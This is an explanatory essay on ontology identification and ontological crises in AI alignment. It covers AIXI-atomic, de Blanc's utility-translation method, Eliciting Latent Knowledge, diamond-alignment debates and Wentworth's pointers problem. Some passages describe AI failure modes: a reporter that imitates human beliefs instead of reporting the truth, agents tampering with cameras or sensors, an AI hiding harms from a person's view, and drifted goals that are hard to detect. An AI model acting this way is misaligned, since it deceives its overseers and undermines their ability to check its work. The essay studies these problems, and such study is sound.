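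AIXI-atomic and the agent that believed it lived in the Game of Life both had the wrong ontology. The Game of Life agent's predictions were often wrong, but AIXI-atomic could predict extremely well, because classical atoms can form a computer that simulates other kinds of physics. More evidence would improve AIXI-atomic's predictions without correcting its goal.

### Why zero probability and constant utility lead to the same behaviour

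The programmers might try to repair AIXI-atomic by letting it consider other kinds of physics. Their utility function would still find no classical carbon atoms in a universe made of quarks, so it would return some constant, such as 0. Yudkowsky points out that this agent would behave like the original.

Let $w$ be the probability that the agent now gives to universes of classical atoms, and let $V(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ if one of those universes is real. If every other universe has utility $c$, the expected utility of the action is

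$$(1 - w)\,c + w\,V(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, and multiplying by $w$ doesn't change which action is best as long as $w$ is greater than 0. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest $V(a)$. The original AIXI-atomic, which gives all other universes zero probability, also maximises $V(a)$.

Suppose the evidence for quantum physics has reduced $w$ to one in a billion, and $c$ is 0. The agent can take one of two actions. The first would turn a mountain into diamond if quantum physics is true, but would make no diamond in a universe of classical atoms. The second would make ten units of diamond outside the giant computer, if there is one. The repaired agent calculates expected utilities of 0 and 0.00000001, so it takes the second action. The original AIXI-atomic calculates 0 and 10, and makes the same choice. Yudkowsky describes both agents as caring only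 about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. The repaired agent ignores the mountain even though it is almost certain that no such diamonds exist.

### Utility rebinding

The programmers wanted the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this the utility rebinding problem. He wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it, although *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had proposed a formal way to translate a utility function between models. The problem may also arise without new physics. Yudkowsky expects an agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

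Rebinding can involve a judgement about what is valuable. An atom of carbon-14 has two more neutrons than one of ordinary carbon-12, but forms the same kinds of bonds. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, a decision that a programmer who had never heard of neutrons could not have made.

Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal. Someone used to valuing whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees have brains similar in structure to human brains, but with a smaller frontal cortex, and they have no recursive language. Redefining "person" in terms of brain areas and abilities would implicitly decide whether chimpanzees count. Yudkowsky suggests separating such judgements from the formal part of the problem, which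 includes how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind.

People can have trouble with rebinding too. Someone who learns that everything consists of atoms may feel that this leaves no room for love, or even for people. Yudkowsky's explanation is that human desires respond to the brain's usual representation of people, not to a description in terms of atoms.

### Proposed remedies

One approach is to make hypotheses readable without deciding in advance what the world is made of. They could all be causal models, in which a programmer can look up the cause of a picture. Yudkowsky's example is dynamic Bayesian networks, causal diagrams that repeat over time, which he expects can represent any computer with limited memory. In a richer language, the best hypothesis might already include diamond in a list of categories, perhaps as number 803,844. But nobody knows of a language that would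 guarantee this. The best network might simulate some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it.

If the model is readable, the programmer could search it for the structure of diamond. Carbon would be something made of six of one kind of part, six of another and six of a third, and diamond would be carbon bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The programmer wouldn't need to know which number the model gives the diamond category, and could repeat the search whenever the model changed. But they would have to guess how the model represents atoms, and the search would find nothing if the model represented a diamond only as a hard, sparkling object.

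A programmer could show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and define a diamond as whatever caused them. But every picture has many causes, including the light that entered the camera, the stone that reflected it and the underground pressure that formed the stone. A varied set of pictures might rule out some of these. Yudkowsky also warns of a problem he calls Christiano's hack, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An advanced agent might conclude that distant superintelligences are simulating many agents with exactly its observations. It would then judge that the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever those superintelligences had chosen.

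When several things in the model fit the description, Yudkowsky thinks the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant instead of maximising a mixture. But it would need to know who its programmers were. If it had learned that programmers consist of classical atoms, it would be unable to find any after discovering quantum physics. Defining them as whoever appears on a particular webcam would tie the goal to sensor readings again, and might fail if the agent got a new webcam.

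The last approach uses the fact that a realistic agent would model the world at several levels of detail. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Its utility function could refer to diamonds at the higher level, while its account of what diamonds are made of changed at the lower one. This would need a theory of probability for models with several levels. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed one, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested starting with two levels and very simple systems, such as half adders, which are circuits that add two binary digits.

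He also thought developers might be able to avoid the problem in practice. If an AI's representation stayed fixed, or changed slowly enough for people to read every update, they could correct its goal by hand. Research might also progress on some parts of the problem sooner than on others. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of differing difficulty, each needing its own methods. One large group of these problems concerns changes in how finely a model divides up the world.

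### Is the problem an artefact of the example?

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Arbital that the more promising approaches define what an AI should do in terms of what it perceives, rather than hand-coding a goal into a fixed ontology. An AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning process to work out what the word means under a new theory of physics. Its beliefs about programmers would change along with its beliefs about physics, and would help it decide which theory of physics to believe.

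Six months later, Christiano wrote that this still seemed a serious concern and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reached the same view. He thought the diamond example was so easy that it tempted people to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach that would clearly fail for human values and almost as clearly for diamonds. When he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, they gave a subtler justification that nobody had published. Christiano accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but he thought the diamond example was a strange way to describe it.

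This is a good objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a picture of what anyone would build. Yudkowsky calls the example unrealistic and concludes that designers should not hard-code utility functions. But the objection also assumes that learning will make a word refer to the right thing and keep referring to it, and Christiano later helped show how this could fail.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI learns to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, then searches for a sequence that leads to a video people would like. But some of these sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer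 questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, but they can supply correct answers only for situations they understand.

Two different reporters could answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in the room, the translator searches those points for a diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases.

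Nobody in this example has defined "diamond" or chosen an ontology for the AI. The AI has learned its whole model, but the developers still can't tell whether the reporter's answers describe the diamond or people's beliefs about it. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case in which the AI predicts with a probabilistic model and the main challenge is finding how that model corresponds to a human one.

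Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator could lose its advantage in simplicity as the predictor grows, so training might not favour it. At first, the direct translator needs to translate only a few concepts, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how a person thinks. But if the predictor came to describe the room in terms of molecules, then atoms and then fields, each step could make the translation longer, while the model of a person would stay the same size.

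The remaining part of Yudkowsky's problem is therefore mainly that we don't know how the AI will represent the world. Christiano and colleagues think a deep disagreement about physics between people and an AI is useful to imagine but unlikely to happen. They worry more about messy models, whose parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They were also unsure how important this was, and said that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A correct translation may not always exist. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into one another, and describes only initial answers.

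### Training an agent to want diamonds

Christiano and colleagues look for any possible case in which a training method would fail, but a particular AI might still have a convenient concept of diamond. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner describes how an agent might come to want diamonds through such a concept. The agent starts as a large network that has already learned about the world from data that includes many diamonds. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and white shiny objects that aren't diamonds. Turner expects this to strengthen a simple tendency to approach whatever activates its diamond concept. Nobody has to decide how pure a diamond must be, because the agent heads for typical ones.

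Turner presents this as a plausible story with made-up details. He is aiming for an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, not as many as possible, and he thinks an agent of the second kind would be unnatural. He leaves open whether the network would form the right concept, whether its motivation would attach to that concept, and what would happen if its ontology changed. For example, an agent that had thought of itself as a robot might discover that it was running on computers spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean to it.

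Nate Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that such training could also produce an agent that likes glittering things, or likes being close to diamonds. He added that an agent that made some diamonds would not solve the original problem, which was meant to teach researchers how to aim an ideal agent reliably at a target. Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve that problem and that choosing it was a serious mistake. He argued that assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to imagine agents that search through every possible plan, and that such agents may be basically impossible to align. He compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the finished network will recognise objects.

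### Tongues and noses

Animals solve a version of this problem when they find substances they need, such as sugar and fat, without having a definition of either. Their tongues and noses respond to the chemicals themselves. These senses are harder to fool than eyes: films and photographs have replaced much of what people used to look at, while synthetic sugar and fat have replaced far less of what they eat. A designer could likewise start with a sensor that responds to diamond as a tongue responds to sugar, and let the agent build its concept of diamond from there. The agent could then no longer meet its goal just by looking at a picture of a diamond on a screen.

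An agent may not need to begin with a definition of diamond if it has a sensor that detects diamonds, much as an animal's tongue detects food. But a sensor can be fooled. Some jewellers' testers measure how well a stone conducts heat, and they can mistake moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon, for diamond. Also, eating uses up food, so an animal has to find more, whereas an agent could keep sensing the same diamond for ever. To make it collect diamonds, the designer would have to make it care about diamonds it wasn't sensing, which it could track only in its world model.

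## What happens to a goal when the agent's ontology changes?

A diamond maximiser that tracks diamonds in its world model faces a further problem if it replaces that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function takes the movement of atoms as input. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The new model may not include atoms, which would leave the utility function without an input and the agent with no way to compare its options. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases like this, where an agent's goal is not defined in the ontology it has adopted.

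An agent that never changed its ontology would avoid ontological crises, but de Blanc thinks it wouldn't be very powerful. An agent that valued only its sensor readings, as AIXI does, would also avoid them, because the possible readings stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this too, because such an agent might manipulate its sensors. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate the goal into the new ontology.

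### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite state models, whose states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left". The model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state. It then produces a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

Each model consists of a table $T^x$ for each motor symbol $x$ and a single table $A$ for the sensors. Each column of $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, starting from a particular state. Each column of $A$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in a particular state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols because the agent still has the same body.

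The utility function $U$ accepts only states of the old model. De Blanc therefore looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones, so that the agent can translate a new state and then score the result. The map is stochastic, meaning that it may spread a new state over several old ones. The utility of new state $j$ is then an average:

$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that the map gives to old state $i$.

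De Blanc sets three conditions on the map. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the two models have exactly the same structure, it should pair each state with its counterpart. If they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to such a pairing. He expects the last condition to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

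To measure how good a map is, he adds a second one from the old states to the new, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps let the agent use each model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. This prediction, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$, should be close to the new model's own, $T_1^x$. Similarly, translating an old state into the new model, predicting there, and translating back should give close to the old model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

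De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the approximation. The divergence is 0 if they match, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to what actually happens. If an outcome is certain, an approximation that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.11. A probability of 0.5 raises this to 0.69, and a probability of 0 makes it infinite. To compare two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses the two maps that minimise

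$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \| \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \| A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \| \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \| A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The first half measures how well the old model can stand in for the new one, and the second half measures the reverse. The sensor terms above follow the description in the paper's text. The published formula has an extra map in each of them, which makes the table sizes incompatible.

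In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper doesn't explain why it uses this divergence, which isn't symmetric. Approximating an even chance by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.51, while approximating 0.9 and 0.1 by an even chance gives 0.37. De Blanc always treats the models' own tables as the truth, which fixes the order of the comparison, but a different measure might have selected a different map.

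### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have 0. It then learns that the corridor has five places.

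His program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the sum. It got stuck at several different solutions, so he ran it ten times and kept the best. The numbers below are the probabilities that this map gives to each old place, followed by the translated utility.

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
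| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map splits the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. He thinks someone could just about argue that it should want to stand one step to the left of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

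The match is only approximate. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the new corridor and moves left. In the new model, it is certain to reach place 2. If the agent instead translates its position into the old model, moves left there and translates back, place 2 gets a probability of only about 0.35, and most of the rest goes to place 1. No map can match the two models perfectly, because the old corridor has no middle.

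The corridor is also an easy test, because the right end has its own sensor reading. An agent that valued that reading would have had the same goal without needing a map. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in old place 2, the translated utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The new middle place would be worth about half as much as new place 2, although the original goal gave every place either 0 or 1. It's much less clear that anyone would want this. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually choose examples where people can see fairly easily how they would want the crisis resolved.

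De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models and would take far too much computation for large ones. With thirty yes-or-no variables, a single table $T^x$ would need more than a billion billion entries. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the models are continuous. He also suggests it may be a mistake to separate uncertainty about which model is true from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A designer could instead write one large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. One LessWrong reader doubted the whole approach, arguing that the choice of an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that it was much too early to look for an algorithm.

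### Keeping the old ontology

An agent could explain every new observation within its old ontology instead of translating its goal, as AIXI-atomic does when it attributes quantum experiments to a giant computer made of classical atoms. A commenter on an article by the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent will behave this way whenever its designers write its prior probabilities and its utility function in the same ontology. Such an agent can never leave that ontology. If the ontology is rich enough, the agent models the new observations using the old parts. Otherwise, it becomes more and more confused. Its utility function still returns numbers, so it has no ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but the numbers may have nothing to do with what the designers wanted. De Blanc's problem arises only for an agent whose beliefs can move to a new ontology while its utility function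 is still defined over the old one.

Wei Dai's 2012 essay *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes those objects as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

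Dai thinks that human world models resemble the robot's original one. They treat the self, other people and ordinary matter as basic, and represent pain almost as a label attached to a person. People can still function after learning physics because they keep their everyday ontology and use the formulas of physics when they need a better prediction, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai finds this rather clever, but doubts it would still work in a future where people could merge their minds or run enormous numbers of copies of themselves.

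### Translating by default

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that people translate their values unless they have a reason not to. If something they value turns out to consist of certain parts, they should feel the same way about those parts as they did about the whole. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a species that values warmth in the outside world, not just the sensation of it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair because physics contains no warmth. Others conclude that warm water was always full of moving particles and just as valuable as they had thought.

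Both groups accept the same physics. Yudkowsky argues that "only fundamental heat is worth having" is a judgement about value, which no experiment can establish. He also says that heat is an unusually easy case, because we can easily picture how jostling particles could melt ice. The case would be harder if the species had always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fires as a single thing. After learning that they were physically different, it might go on valuing both or change its mind about one.

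A commenter on Dai's essay proposed a way to translate a goal without searching for a map like de Blanc's. One process already forms a person's mental picture of the world, and another assigns a value to that picture. Combining them gives a way to value the world, whatever it consists of. This would cover the everyday cases but preserve every mistake in the picture. If a photograph of a diamond makes an agent that values diamonds believe a diamond is in front of it, the combined process assigns a high value to the photograph.

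### Deciding again what to value

A new ontology can also include distinctions that the agent's old goal didn't cover. Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital are whether carbon-14 counts as carbon and whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. A method like de Blanc's would settle such questions without anyone noticing. If carbon-14 behaves almost exactly like the carbon in the old model, the best map from the new model to the old one will treat it as carbon and give it the same value. That might be right for a goal about diamonds. But the same method would decide the moral question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person by how closely the two models match.

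In his 2022 essay *Science informed normativity*, Richard Ngo asks whether reasonable people who reformulated their values in a better ontology would end up closer together. In one of his examples, an egoist and a utilitarian both come to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist, who used to care only about a single future self, now has some reason to care about other people who are partly the same person as the egoist, which brings the two sets of values closer. In another example, two people who both object to coercion come to see the mind as a collection of competing parts. One decides it's wrong for a part of the mind to bully the others with guilt, while the other still objects only to coercion between people. Ngo doubts that either of them has found the only reasonable translation of their old values.

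He notes that some standard of reasonableness is necessary, because an agent can always pretend it still has the old ontology and act on its old values. But the standard uses concepts such as "belief" and "value", which may also change as people learn more about minds.

### Dropping the goal

An agent might find no acceptable translation and give up the goal. LessWrong gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis, since a believer's aims may stop making sense once the belief is gone. Dai considers this a mild case, because someone who stops believing in gods can keep an ontology of people and matter, which is far closer to the old one than a world of particles would be. But Dai takes seriously the possibility that human values have no good translation into physics. Evolution put human world models together haphazardly, and many people would reject a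 translation that seemed arbitrary.

Requiring consistent values doesn't determine whether an agent should translate a value or drop it. Arbital compares someone who is confused about warmth with two people who aren't. One of the two no longer cares about warmth, and the other values the motion of particles. Both have consistent values and neither wants to change, so Yudkowsky appeals directly to the confused person's intuitions, arguing that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

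### How bad could a failed translation be?

The AI Alignment Forum lists an informal typology by Stuart Armstrong among the notable posts on ontological crises. Armstrong considers what might happen if a method like de Blanc's failed.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world at all | Very unlikely, since its own reasoning led to the new model | None |
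| It has a scrambled goal that it can't influence | Likelihood unknown | Low |
| It has a scrambled goal that it can influence | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a little noise | Some safety precautions may still work | High |

A badly wrong but still recognisable goal can be more dangerous than a bizarre one, because a bizarre goal might give the agent away, while the other agent could be hard to tell from one that was working properly. These ratings are Armstrong's judgements, and commenters disputed some of them. Armstrong expected an agent with no influence over its utility to do nothing. One commenter replied that it would act on any remote chance of influence. For example, an agent that cared only about moving a speck of dust on a distant planet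 that probably didn't exist would still take over the universe in case the planet did exist. The same arithmetic led the repaired AIXI-atomic to ignore a mountain of diamond because of a one-in-a-billion hypothesis. Armstrong answered that the category covers only agents for which influence is impossible, not merely very difficult.

Another objection was that parts of the agent, such as a program that manages its memory, might keep pursuing their own narrow tasks after the overall goal stopped guiding them.

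### Small worlds and growing awareness

Decision theorists deal with a milder form of the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage pointed out that people don't make decisions by considering the whole world in full detail. They use what he called a small world, which ignores most distinctions. Someone choosing between two cars may treat owning each car as a definite outcome, although what it will be like to own one depends on many things that this description omits. An outcome in the small world is therefore really a gamble in a larger one, and its utility should be an average:

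$$U(o) = \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid o)\, U(o')$$

where each $o'$ is one of the more detailed outcomes that the small world lumps together as $o$.

This equation gives the coarse utility when the detailed ones are known. An agent that has just discovered the details has to work out the detailed utilities from the coarse one, and the equation doesn't give it a unique answer. Suppose a diamond was worth 1 before the agent knew about isotopes, and it now believes that one diamond in ten consists of carbon-14. It could value both kinds at 1. It could also value carbon-14 diamonds at 0 and the others at about 1.11, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. Both choices are consistent with everything the agent preferred when it couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

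Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent's utility function scores complete physical configurations of the universe. Under the alternative view, an agent assigns expected values to the events it can think about and doesn't need a most detailed level of description. Discovering new physics would then not automatically leave its values undefined, but the agent would still have to decide how much to value carbon-14 diamonds once it could think about them.

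Economists have also studied agents that discover possibilities they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that such an agent should shift probability to the new possibilities while keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose an agent gives a 0.3 probability to a box holding a diamond and 0.7 to its being empty. It then learns that moissanite exists, and gives a 0.2 probability to the box holding that instead. The remaining 0.8 is split in the same 3 to 7 ratio, with 0.24 for a diamond and 0.56 for an empty box. The rule doesn't determine how much probability moissanite should get. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out states the agent used to think possible.

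Karni and Vierø also assume that becoming aware of new options doesn't change how an agent ranks the gambles it already knew about. The agent with the box would rank any two gambles between a diamond and nothing just as it did before it had heard of moissanite, but it would still have to decide how much it valued moissanite. This problem is easier than de Blanc's, because diamonds and empty boxes remain in the larger set of outcomes. The agent that regulates temperature may find no atoms in its new model, so it first has to work out which of the new states, if any, correspond to the old ones.

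### When the causal model changes but the goal does not

An agent can sometimes abandon its whole causal model without having an ontological crisis. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the example of a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, which would reduce the population from 1 to 0 on the paper's scale. After the cost of the bounty, this would give him a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he did nothing. But people breed cobras for the money and some escape, so the population rises to 2 and his utility falls to −5.

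The governor had given this result a probability of zero, so he can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agents fallback beliefs for every possible observation, including those the agents consider impossible. The governor adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. His goal needs no translation, because every model in the paper contains a variable for utility, which in this example depends on the number of snakes and the cost of the bounty. He still means the same thing by "snake" and has only revised his beliefs about what affects the number of snakes.

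Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its model is incomplete but can't say what is missing. It estimates the probability $\xi$ that an action will lead to a surprise, and assigns a value $v^*$ to whatever might follow. Suppose an experiment has a 0.1 chance of a surprise worth 20 and is otherwise worth 5. Its expected value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the agent prefers it to a safe action worth 6. If the surprise were worth only 10, the experiment would be worth 5.5 and the agent would choose the safe action. A diamond maximiser would face a similar choice before an experiment in fundamental physics. To estimate $v^*$, it would have to guess how well its goal would carry over to a theory it couldn't yet describe.

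### Can a learning agent have a fixed final goal?

Many writers on the risks of AI argue that a rational agent would never change its final goal, for the same reason that the "realistic" chess program did not change its utility function. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and argues that it fails because an agent's goal depends on how the agent understands the world.

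One of Totschnig's reasons concerns what a goal means. He borrows an example from Steve Petersen, in which a superintelligence has turned all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, into objects shaped like paperclips. It isn't obvious that these objects are paperclips if nobody can ever use them. A technical definition would be more precise, but Totschnig argues that it would still depend on scientific theories that might turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. He compares the agent to someone today who receives instructions about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. The instructions are impossible to carry out literally, so the alternative is to work out what the people who wrote them would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

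Defenders of the finality argument can reply that the goal is still nominally the same, and that the agent has only learned more about how to achieve it. As Totschnig acknowledges, the philosopher Nick Bostrom foresaw that an AI might go through ontological crises. Bostrom hoped the AI would come to understand its original goal better, but said that how to ensure this was an open question. Totschnig thinks that nobody can predict how an AI will come to see the world, and that reinterpreting its goal therefore amounts to choosing one for itself.

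The finality argument is incomplete because it assumes that the agent can use its present utility function to compare possible successors to that function. A diamond maximiser considering a switch to paperclips can do this, because it can predict that it would then make fewer diamonds. But if its old function couldn't distinguish carbon-14 from other carbon, it can't use that function to choose between a translation of its goal that counts carbon-14 and one that doesn't. The agent still has a reason to preserve its goal, but the goal doesn't specify which translation would preserve it.

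An agent whose goal has to be reinterpreted doesn't necessarily choose the new goal itself. In de Blanc's proposal, the programmers would decide how to translate the utility function and apply the method to every ontology before they turned the agent on. The result might surprise them, but the agent wouldn't have chosen it. Totschnig also concludes that fears of a paperclip-maximising AI are unfounded. This is too strong, because if nobody can predict how an agent will reinterpret its goal, the new interpretation could be just as destructive.

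Totschnig's other reason is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that it considered valid. This assumes that recognising a goal as unsupported would stop the agent from pursuing it. In the idealised agent, "no value supports making paperclips" would be one more belief in the world model. It could change the agent's predictions, but it wouldn't change the value that the utility function assigns to a paperclip. Totschnig's argument therefore applies to agents that need a justification for their goals, and he would have to show that every general intelligence needs one.

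Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, criticises both sides. She finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a rigid idea of what a paperclip is, but doesn't think this proves one couldn't exist. She also questions whether an agent needs to change its utility function to count as autonomous. An agent with a fixed aim of serving humanity could make paperclips until there were enough, then turn to something else, and most people would probably call it autonomous.

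She objects that the finality argument requires the agent to predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can do this, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. An agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might still change it by accident. Research into fundamental physics could cause such a change, because the agent would have to decide whether to do the research while still using its old ontology.

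## How can an AI serve values that are defined in someone else's world model?

An agent that adopts a new ontology has to translate its own goal into it. An AI that tries to help a person has a similar task, but the goal is the person's and is defined in the person's world model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes this version of the problem. The idealised agent in the essay represents a human, and the AI helping that human has a different and probably better world model.

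A later review of the essay by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy notes that this closely resembles de Blanc's problem. But de Blanc could write down both of his models as tables, and nobody can do that for a person's world model. The AI and its designers can watch what the person does and perhaps examine their brain, but they can't read the model directly, and the person can't fully describe it.

### The person as an idealised agent

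Wentworth's stand-in for a human has a causal diagram as its world model and maximises expected utility:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; E[\,u(X) \mid do(A = a)\,]$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's model, $u$ for the person's utility function and $E$ for the expected value. $do(A = a)$ means the person sets the action $A$ to $a$, so the calculation includes the action's effects but ignores its usual causes. For example, people with umbrellas are often out in the rain, but picking up an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

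Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, including the trees, cars and other people that human values mostly concern. This makes it harder for an AI to help, because a latent variable may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the physical world. The person may also never have estimated it, since people can value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about.

Even if the person does think about a latent variable, they may never observe enough to determine its value. Wentworth's example is a customer who pays to have a name engraved on a plaque and sent out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, the customer might never find out, but they still wanted the name to be on the spacecraft.

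Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. A solution would also have to explain what "correspond" means. The name comes from how latent variables seem to the person who has them. "Tree" feels like a pointer to something outside the model rather than a variable in it. Wentworth thinks "tree" has a counterpart in the world. The same pattern recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. "Perpetual motion machine" probably has no counterpart.

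### What could an AI do for ghosts?

Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to actually be happy, so a comforting lie would not be enough. But if there are no ghosts, there is no fact about their happiness for an AI to change. Wentworth concludes that human values are defined only within human world models, and that talking about their "actually being satisfied" outside those models is a kind of category mistake. Yet an AI that aimed only to make people feel satisfied would have reason to deceive them. People seem to want their values to depend both on the real state of the world and on objects that may exist only in their heads.

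One reader saw no difficulty here, since a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and otherwise there is nothing to do. That seems right for someone whose other values don't depend on ghosts. In 2021 Abram Demski described a harder case, in which keeping the ghosts of one's ancestors happy is the reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. A person with these beliefs who learned that there were no ghosts would eventually find another way to live, but beforehand they might not trust their first reaction to the news. An AI could predict that reaction perfectly and still not know what the person would endorse after careful thought.

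Another reader replied that few of anyone's values really depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in them will still protect their family. This makes the ghost case less alarming, but Demski's larger worry is that an AI's most accurate model might have no variable for tables or happiness either.

### Rankings, choices and what they leave out

An AI could try to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Suppose one world contains a genocide that nobody reports. Its pictures look like those of a peaceful world, so the person ranks the two equally. In a third world, the news shows mass graves, and the person ranks that world lower. The AI could conclude that people object to news coverage of genocide. Wentworth traces this failure to the gap between a world's utility, $u(X)$, and the person's estimate of it from a few pictures.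 An AI that maximises the estimate will favour whatever makes bad things hard to notice.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. This would work if the person were an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate world model, and knew where the AI's actions fitted into that model. Real people can't trace all the effects of a complicated plan, and they may be wrong about the effects they do trace. Sometimes the action isn't in their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have been in a medieval farmer's. It is also difficult to test how accurate the person's model is. Models are usually tested on how well they predict observations, but the AI needs to know how accurate the model's latent variables are, and it isn't clear what accuracy means for a variable that corresponds to nothing in the world.

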